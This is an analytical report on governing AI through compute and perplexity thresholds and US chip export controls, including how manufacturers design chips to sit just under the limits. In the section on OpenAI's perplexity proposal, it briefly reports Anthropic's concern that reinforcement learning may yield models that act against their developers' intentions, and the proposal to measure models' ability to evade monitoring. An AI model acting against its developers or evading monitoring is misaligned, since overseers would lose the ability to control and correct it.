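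| Threshold (FLOP) | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 10²⁵ | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 1 | 69 |
| 10²³ | 200 | 0 | 188 |

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ catches four more dangerous models and covers 16 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than four times as bad as covering a harmless one. For a threshold of 10²⁴, missing a dangerous model would have to be more than 24 times as bad, and for 10²³, more than 119 times as bad.

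The acceptable ratio of harmless models covered to dangerous models missed depends on what the threshold triggers. If a developer only has to file a report, covering a harmless model wastes some staff time. Missing a dangerous one deprives the government of a warning, though it might still get one from a journalist or a rival company. A ban makes both mistakes more serious. People lose the use of every harmless model it stops, and a dangerous model below the threshold is legal to build, and there may be no later check to catch it. Anyone who thinks such a model could kill a great many people will accept a ban on a very large number of harmless ones to avoid missing it.

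### What a ban would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted such a ban for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Owners would have to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

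The prohibition starts at a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider a threshold that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, so the threshold has to allow for that progress.

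Some models close to the most advanced of 2025 were only slightly above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's agreement would prohibit new training runs of that size, but both models fall below the EU's threshold.

A cluster at the registration limit of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers, would need a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at full utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, and five years at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. The owner of an unregistered cluster therefore couldn't easily break the ban. But the same chips could perform 10²² FLOP in as little as four days, so registration alone wouldn't reveal every run that needed approval.

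A lower threshold gives regulators many more places to watch. The next table assumes 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic and a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, the total that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for the end of 2025.

| What the agency wants to find | H100s needed | Most clusters of that size the world's chips could fill |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 680 |
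| A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 6,800 |
| A 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 68,000 |
| Any cluster that must register | 16 | 1.4 million |

The real numbers are much lower, because most chips are in large data centres. Even so, an agency that enforces a reporting duty at 10²⁶ can probably name every company it needs to write to, while MIRI's inspectors would have to find small firms and university departments with a few servers. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to do much of the searching, with help from supply-chain records, electricity data and whistleblowers.

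Even a threshold of 10²⁴ wouldn't stay safe if algorithms kept improving, so the agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors would verify the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, since there is nothing to count. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

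### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but that it generally shouldn't decide which safeguards a developer has to adopt.

Their case starts from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and how well the resulting model predicts text. Models that predict better tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and more people are likely to rely on them. Compute is therefore loosely correlated with risk.

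Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally produce a weaker model, which is partly what the regulator wanted. Because compute is expensive, small companies mostly fall below the threshold.

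Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates are closer than compute to what regulators care about. But evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and testing every model would take far more experts than any government has. The number of users is useful too, but nobody knows it before release. So regulators would start with compute, which is easier to measure, and use the other measures only for the few models above the threshold.

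A developer above the threshold would have to tell the regulator about its model and spend money on understanding the risks. The findings would then determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler would allow temporary precautions based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can remove them if the model turns out to be harmless. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and testers find that one model gives substantial help with biological weapons while the other doesn't. If safeguards depended only on FLOP, both models would need the same ones.

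Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that compute is good enough even for the first step. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones released a year or so earlier, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

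The gap in compute was narrower than the gap in size. At six operations per parameter for each token, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion took about 7.2 × 10²³, or about a fifth as much. That improvement is still large enough that a threshold meant to catch every model with a particular ability would fail.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. They agree that better algorithms weaken any fixed number, but expect the change to be gradual. Hooker's examples show that this year's small models can beat last year's large ones, but a regulator can still use compute to find this year's best models. The examples are a much stronger objection to a rule meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. Ball's critique of thresholds has the same limits.

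### Reasoning, distillation and tools

Epoch AI raised three more specific objections in an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Google DeepMind has an interest in the outcome because it develops models that the thresholds cover, but the evidence for the objections is mostly public.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In post-training, developers refine it, and since 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. Epoch AI's first objection is that a FLOP of this reinforcement learning can raise capability far more than a FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while o1, a reasoning model probably built from it, scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks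 the additional training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer before answering.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 5 × 10²³ FLOP of reasoning training. The total of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold, but the model may be more capable than one pretrained with several times as much compute.

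Regulators can at least count the compute used in both pretraining and further training, as the EU and California do. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because further training usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. That advice is now out of date. Epoch AI reports that the compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, a pace no developer could sustain for long, and that it could soon make up most of the total. Counting every stage includes this compute, but doesn't measure how much more each FLOP achieves.

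Epoch AI's second objection is that developers also use compute in ways that neither stage includes. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a student whose own training took only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a regulator who counted only the student's run would exempt it. Developers also use models to write training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. They also train separate reward models to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

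The EU counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but the executive order didn't. A hardware count is less open to this objection than a FLOP count. If one company trains the teacher, student and reward models, all the work happens on its chips, and an inspector needn't decide which run it belongs to. The hardware count fails when a small company trains a student model on answers from somebody else's model, because the small company never needs many chips.

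The third objection is that a model can do much more after training if it is given web search, a place to run programs and more computation for each answer. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which provides tools that make Anthropic's Claude models far better at programming. No measure of training compute can capture these gains. The chip count limits how many copies of a model a company can run and for how long, but a single copy with good tools may need only one server. Evaluators would have to test the model with realistic tools, and test it again when better tools appear.

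Epoch AI still accepts that compute thresholds can identify models for scrutiny, even if they can't predict ability precisely, and it expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. Heim and Koessler take a similar position. But if regulators count a shrinking share of the relevant compute, they may eventually fail even to identify the leading models.

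### How fast capability per FLOP is changing

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much more developers now get from the same amount of compute. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly documented method of building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model-building methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

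If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would then match a run of 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using 2019 methods. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the rate for large models could be quite different. They also left out reasoning training. But most of the measured gain came from data, which is awkward for inspectors because a company needs no additional chips or electricity to improve its training text.

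Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

OpenAI then published figures on how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted unseen computer code after pretraining. This measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

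These figures don't show how much capability OpenAI got from each FLOP. METR plotted loss against release dates rather than compute, so better methods and bigger training runs could both have contributed to the faster fall in loss. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed this and applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, loss shouldn't keep falling this fast. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that the change was less clear than OpenAI's.

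Two broad indices of capability, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, which loss doesn't measure. Progress is evidently fast, but legislators can't draw a dependable annual rate for lowering a FLOP threshold from the evidence.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

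Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to limit what comes out of pretraining rather than the compute that goes in. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that they all report perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. The calculation is:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in the test, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A log-perplexity of 0.70 means the geometric average of these probabilities is about 50%.

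Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

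A perplexity limit would address one of the main weaknesses of FLOP thresholds. If a company halves the compute it needs through better data or algorithms, its FLOP total falls but its model's perplexity doesn't rise. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity better than compute alone for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌",Anthropic回应*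 (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other objections are that companies could easily worsen their loss figure without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would also track each model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three follow the danger more closely than loss does, but specialists would have to measure them.

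Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He fitted a line to 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, predicting their scores on Epoch AI's capability index from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under the limit, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models. If those companies had to stop improving pretraining, they would presumably put more effort into everything else.

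### Testing perplexity against the five questions

A clerk can compare a reported perplexity with a limit, but someone with access to the model before post-training, usually the developer's own engineer, has to measure it. Perplexity in its present form therefore fails the first question. An independent laboratory could run the test instead and send the clerk a certificate, as laboratories already do for the specifications of chips sold to China.

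Regulators can check chip counts against invoices and electricity bills, but they have no outside record to confirm a company's claim about how well its model predicts text, because nobody else has a reason to keep one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for every developer. The tester would still need proof that the company had supplied its newest model rather than a weaker one from months earlier.

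The error could easily be too large for such a precise limit. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 corresponds to an average probability between about 50.7% and 49.7%, and OpenAI would cross it in about seven weeks at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test set was small. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.70, and another splits it into 1,700 tokens with 0.60. Multiplying gives totals of 910 and 1,020, so the second model predicted the passage less well despite its lower score per token. Davidmanheim warns that this difference in tokens would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's in a simple comparison. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens largely solves the problem.

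Perplexity's clearest failure is that companies can manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company could make smaller changes to its training data or method that are much harder to classify as cheating. Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, then retrain the model briefly to see whether hidden ability appeared. Evading a chip limit, by contrast, requires buying and hiding expensive equipment.

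Perplexity tracks the ability a model gains from pretraining more closely than FLOP does, but it doesn't capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning and tools. It also doesn't correspond to any particular danger. Pachocki acknowledges that it isn't tied to tests officials could act on, and says he doesn't know what abilities will appear in the range he singles out.

Larsen and colleagues still think that a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry most about improvements that companies would discover but not use while the limit applied. If someone stole those improvements, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump quickly. A FLOP ban without restrictions on research has the same weakness. Inspectors who count chips would have no warning, because the company could retrain its model on the chips it already had.

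## How firms adapt to a published number, and how rules are revised

Companies plan around any limit a government publishes. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control behaviour. Goodhart's law applies to TPP and FLOP because they are only proxies for what a chip or model can do, and a company can often lower the number without much effect on capability.

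A sharp threshold gives firms more reason to stay just under it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. A chip just under a limit is about as useful as one just over it, but the manufacturer can sell the first one freely.

A number can fail to serve its aim even when no firm is gaming it. Suppose a rule applies to sites with more than 1,000 AI chips. An owner with 1,100 chips who sells 150 of them has complied, even if the sale makes nobody safer. An owner with 1,100 who reports 950 has lied. An owner who keeps 900 chips and replaces them with faster ones every few years has done nothing to avoid the rule, yet the site's capacity may grow tenfold. Better algorithms cause similar drift in FLOP thresholds, which Ansari calls the most widely discussed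 structural threat to compute-based governance. Inspections can catch a false report, but regulators need a better rule to deal with lawful adjustment and drift.

### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

US chip limits have gone through this cycle several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security's original rule, published in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022) and scored at least 4,800 in the unit that became TPP. Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

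A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to avoid only one. It kept the A100's processing speed, slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that production began in the third quarter of 2022, so Nvidia must have had the design ready by about the time the rule appeared. The government had warned it in August that chips matching the A100 on both measures would need a licence.

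TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (March 2023) described a similar product, the H800, which was an H100 with slower links. Its TPP was more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence. Slower links lengthen training, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* notes, but not by enough to stop a capable developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

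### The 2023 limits and the H20

A year after the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reported that some chips outside the limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. Companies had also complained that the 2022 rule used the word "operations" without defining it, and BIS agreed that this allowed several ways to do the calculation. It considered publishing a guide but instead rewrote the definition, which produced TPP.

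BIS also expected manufacturers to respond by selling more, smaller chips, so it added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

(The area includes only silicon made with the more advanced types of transistor.) An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia had divided the design into four chips, each would have had a TPP of 3,956, below the limit, but the density would still have been 19.4. The 2023 rule therefore set limits on both:

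| Requirement for sending a data-centre chip to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, which BIS would probably refuse | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, which BIS would probably refuse | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Within a month of the rule's release, SemiAnalysis published the specifications of three new Nvidia chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and described them as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell just outside even the notice requirement. The rule did succeed in making Nvidia build the H20 to be far slower than the H100 at arithmetic. But it no longer limited links between chips and had never limited memory, so Nvidia could still make the H20 very good at running models.

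The US government restricted the H20 on 9 April 2025 by sending Nvidia a notice rather than issuing a new rule. According to a stock-market filing by Nvidia (2025), the company needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. In its results the following month, Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025).

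### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls by moving chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth from likely refusal to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, qualifies for this review.

The rule is more permissive but much harder to design around. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026. Nvidia therefore can't repeat what it did with the A800 and the H20, which it designed to fit earlier limits. Applicants also have to explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch.

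The definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also require manufacturers to count all memory bandwidth that they haven't already counted as link speed. Otherwise, a manufacturer might route some of a chip's memory through a different kind of connection and leave it out of the total.

There is also a limit on volume. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States since the chip's launch. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates how many H200s this allows:

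2,000,000 sold × 85% to US customers × 50% = 850,000

That is more than twice CNAS's estimate of what Chinese factories would produce in 2026, but less than half of the two million or more that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. If officials also approved every older chip that fits the limits, the total could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

CNAS calls the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", and IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) also describes enforcement as weak. This criticism is convincing for the promises about who will use the chips, because exporters have to rely on Chinese companies to screen their own customers, even where that conflicts with the Chinese government's wishes. It is less convincing for the rule's numerical limits, since a laboratory can measure bandwidth and an auditor can compare Nvidia's sales figures with its invoices.

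### How long the corrections took

| Gap in the rules | When it was public | When the government acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip with slower links needed no licence | November 2022 | November 2023 | 12 months |
| The rules ignored memory | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months |
| Chinese companies could rent chips abroad | October 2023 at the latest | November 2026 | 37 months |

These delays occurred even though the problems were already known. The H20's specifications were public before the rule it was designed to comply with took effect. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned BIS about rented chips, and the bureau replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

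Meanwhile, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, presumably nearly all of it before the government intervened, and later rules can't recover chips that have already been sold.

### Dividing a total

Chip designers adapt by changing the product. Companies that face a limit on how many chips they hold or use can instead divide the total, because every such limit applies to some unit, such as a building, a company or a supplier's contract. A company that holds five times the limit can comply by spreading its chips over five units.

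A firm can more easily stay under a per-unit limit when adding a unit costs little. Another data centre is expensive, another subsidiary is cheap, and a second supplier may cost nothing. Drafters should therefore count by whichever unit is hardest to multiply, and add up all the compute within it. The term "linked data centers" does this for buildings by grouping them together.

For companies, the equivalent is the ultimate parent. By 2023, BIS had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It responded by applying the ultimate-parent test to buyers of controlled chips anywhere in the world. Creating another subsidiary doesn't change the result of the test, because the new subsidiary has the same ultimate parent.

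The test works less well when nobody is clearly in charge. If three investors each own a third of a data-centre company, it may have no ultimate parent. A rule could attribute the company's chips to every investor who owns more than, say, 25% of it. Some chips would then be counted three times, which is acceptable if it only leads to a request for information but unfair if it leads to a fine.

Dividing purchases among suppliers is harder to deal with, because no single seller can see the total. The 50% cap has this problem. If three server builders each applied to export 400,000 H200s, each application would fit under CNAS's figure of 850,000, but together they would exceed it by 350,000. The rule requires each applicant to show that total exports are within the cap, but a server builder doesn't know what its competitors have shipped. BIS would have to keep the total itself, adding each licence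 as it grants it.

Firms can also get around a calendar-year limit by spreading their use across two years. Suppose a customer may use 10 million chip-hours in a calendar year without reporting. It could use 8 million between October and December and another 8 million between January and March, and stay under the limit in both years. A rolling total for the previous 12 months would show all 16 million, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could calculate it just as easily.

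### Two limits that work against each other

The 2022 rule used two measures but was still easy to satisfy, because it applied only to chips that exceeded both limits. Two limits are much stronger if exceeding either one triggers the rule. The change from "and" to "or" in 2023 probably mattered as much as the choice of measures.

The measures also have to respond differently to the same change in design. TPP and memory bandwidth both fall when a manufacturer makes a smaller chip. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, so it exceeds both January 2026 limits. Half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, and would meet both limits, although two of them could do roughly the same work as one B200. Only the requirement that the chip was already on sale would exclude the half-size chip.

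Performance density pairs well with TPP because it doesn't change when a manufacturer divides a chip. To lower it, the manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same amount of computing, which adds to the cost of every chip. For a site's total stock of chips, the equivalent pair is an inventory and an electricity bill.

### Reports, surprise checks and designations

Governments can also require reports from companies below the limit. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter sending China a chip in the notice band has to tell BIS before the first shipment under a purchase order. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. This duty is light, and it lets officials see a product before it reaches customers.

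But the notice band has a lower edge too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below it. A better version might have no lower edge for new products, so that chip designers would send BIS the specifications of every new data-centre chip before selling it abroad. Few companies design these chips, and each releases only a few a year, so this would produce little paperwork. It would have given BIS slightly earlier notice of the H20, though the bureau already had the information it needed about that chip and had not decided what to do.

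Regulators can also learn from comparing reports across sites. If 40 data centres declare between 11 and 12 million TPP and only five declare between 12 and 13 million, many of the 40 have probably planned to stay below the 12 million threshold. A clerk can see this from a simple chart. Most of the sites just below the threshold may be legal, but it makes sense to inspect them more often, while still choosing some of the others at random.

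Unannounced checks matter more for a limit on an owner's stock of chips than for a limit on a chip's design, because the owner can move chips out before a count and back afterwards. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS is to routinely check what exporters certify, "using any methods it deems appropriate". That would allow unannounced checks but doesn't require them. BIS can carry them out at American exporters and laboratories, but it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a buyer in China, so a surprise visit there is unlikely.

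The remaining option is a reserve power to designate a product or company that complies with the number but defeats its purpose. The April 2025 notice on the H20 worked this way. It took effect immediately and described the problem in general terms, so Nvidia couldn't escape it by renaming the chip or slightly changing the processor. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

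Designation is the fastest way to respond when companies lawfully adjust to a limit, and companies that expect designation have less reason to design to the limit. It also gives officials a lot of discretion. The government reversed its position on the H20 within about four months, for reasons that had more to do with trade than the chip. CNAS similarly regards the January 2026 limits as a statement of current policy, because the administration can approve exports above them whenever it likes.

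### Four ways to update a number

| Method | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators set it in statute | California's 10²⁶ operations | Companies can plan for years | Slow to change |
| An agency changes it | US limits on chips | Quick | Officials can reverse it just as quickly |
| It follows output or sales | The 50% cap on exports to China | Nobody has to decide anything | Companies supply, and can influence, the figures |
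| It expires on a set date | One amendment in the 2023 chip rule | Forces a review | The rule may lapse by default |

A 1997 US law required exporters to notify the government before sending computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to China, Russia and dozens of other countries. The president could raise this limit, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. By 1999 Apple was advertising a desktop computer powerful enough to fall under export controls. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000, and by 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, 95 times the original. Setting the limit in law gave companies little certainty, because everyone knew it would have to change.

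BIS can change rules quickly because export control law exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. But BIS took 18 months to formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule after deciding not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster says that in the meantime companies couldn't be sure which parts of the rule were still valid, including parts that only restated earlier guidance.

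A number could also follow the industry automatically. For example, a site's threshold could be a fixed share of the previous year's chip output:

Next year's threshold = share × total TPP of the AI chips shipped this year

A threshold tied to shipments would rise from 12 million TPP to 24 million if shipments doubled. Manufacturers would report their total shipments, and a clerk would calculate the new threshold. This suits a rule meant to cover the largest few sites, since the number covered would stay fairly steady. It is wrong for a rule meant to catch dangerous models, because developers need less compute to build an equally dangerous model as algorithms improve, so the threshold should fall even while shipments rise.

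The 50% cap on exports to China comes closest to this method. US customers have mostly moved on to newer chips, so their total purchases of H200s have levelled off, and so has the cap. CNAS notes that if American computing power keeps growing about threefold a year while exports stay fixed, the American lead will widen. But Nvidia can export one more H200 to China for every two more it sells in the United States. A formula also doesn't make sales predictable when another government is involved. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. It announced a restart later that month.

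Expiry dates are rare in the chip rules. The 2023 rule contained one amendment that lapsed on 1 January 2026, but its limits on TPP and density had no end date. If a duty expires unless it is renewed, companies gain by delaying the review. They have a reason to bring evidence and get the review finished if the threshold instead becomes stricter by default.

Companies generally want long notice of any change. After the 2022 rule, one asked BIS for delayed starting dates, and the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. That is a good argument against announcing a particular limit far in advance, but not against announcing the date of the next review. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) cited press reports that BIS would update its chip rules at least once a year. A review every October would have covered the H20 in October 2024, six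 months before the government acted, and Nvidia would have known the date when it placed its orders.

An annual review is still too slow for a product that a company can design in weeks, so the agency would also need the power to designate individual products for control. To limit the damage from sudden decisions, each designation could lapse after, say, 180 days unless the agency has published a limit that captures the reason for it. Nvidia would still have lost money on the H20, but the government would have had to state in numbers what was wrong with the chip.

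## Dividing the work between clerks, auditors and a few experts

An agency that requires companies to report their chips has to decide who reads the reports. Staff with no knowledge of machine learning can do most of the reading, as long as they pass the few hard questions to someone who can answer them.

### One report's path through an agency

Avellar and Grunewald outline a review in which companies upload documents to an online platform, software checks them, and BIS officers read the ones that look risky. Adding a visit and a small technical team would bring the process to five steps. Suppose a data centre in Johor files a half-yearly report listing 10,000 H100s, their serial numbers and the customers who rent them.

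Software checks the report first. It can reject a report with a blank field, a repeated serial number or a part number that Nvidia has never used, but it can't verify that the chips exist.

The software then compares the report with records from other sources, such as export licences, shipping filings and invoices. If the report lists 10,000 chips but these records show that the site received 10,400, a clerk can ask the owner about the other 400 without technical knowledge. The comparison doesn't work if there is no outside record, which is often the case for resold chips.

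A generalist, perhaps a former customs officer or bank examiner, reads the owner's reply. The owner says 240 chips went back to Nvidia for repair and 160 are in a storeroom. The generalist can confirm the repairs with Nvidia and order a visit to the storeroom. The report also shows that a Chinese company rents 900 of the H100s, or 14.2 million TPP, which is above the remote-access threshold. The owner has no licence for this and says the customer runs a commercial recommender system, which is exempt. The generalist can establish that the customer owns a shopping website, but not what it is running on the chips.

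An auditor visits the site, counts the chips in the storeroom, checks a sample of the others, and copies the allocation logs and network diagrams for the 900 rented chips. This takes care rather than expertise. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with genuine-looking labels, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An auditor can guard against both tricks without engineering training.

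Only the question about the recommender system goes to the technical team. Older recommender systems spend much of their time looking up stored records of shoppers and products, while language models mostly multiply matrices. Newer recommender systems look more like language models, so the team may not be able to tell the two apart from usage readings. The agency would face far fewer of these disputes if the rule required the owner to prove that an exemption applies.

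### What goes wrong in BIS's current checks

BIS already has a simpler process for checking exports of all kinds. A specialist in the United States picks a shipment, an officer visits the foreign buyer, and a supervisor approves a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal 2022 and 2023. The failures it describes were nearly all clerical. Of 157 checks, 111 lacked supporting records in the bureau's system, and for seven of them staff couldn't find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. Most of the specialists didn't know about the bureau's guide to choosing targets or didn't use it,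 and searched millions of shipping records by hand.

Follow-up was also poor. Staff should have added the companies involved in 94 unverified checks to an internal watch list within days. They did so promptly in 26 cases, took more than a year in 23 and never did it in 15. A month later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that managers hadn't made sure open checks on shipments to China and Hong Kong took place.

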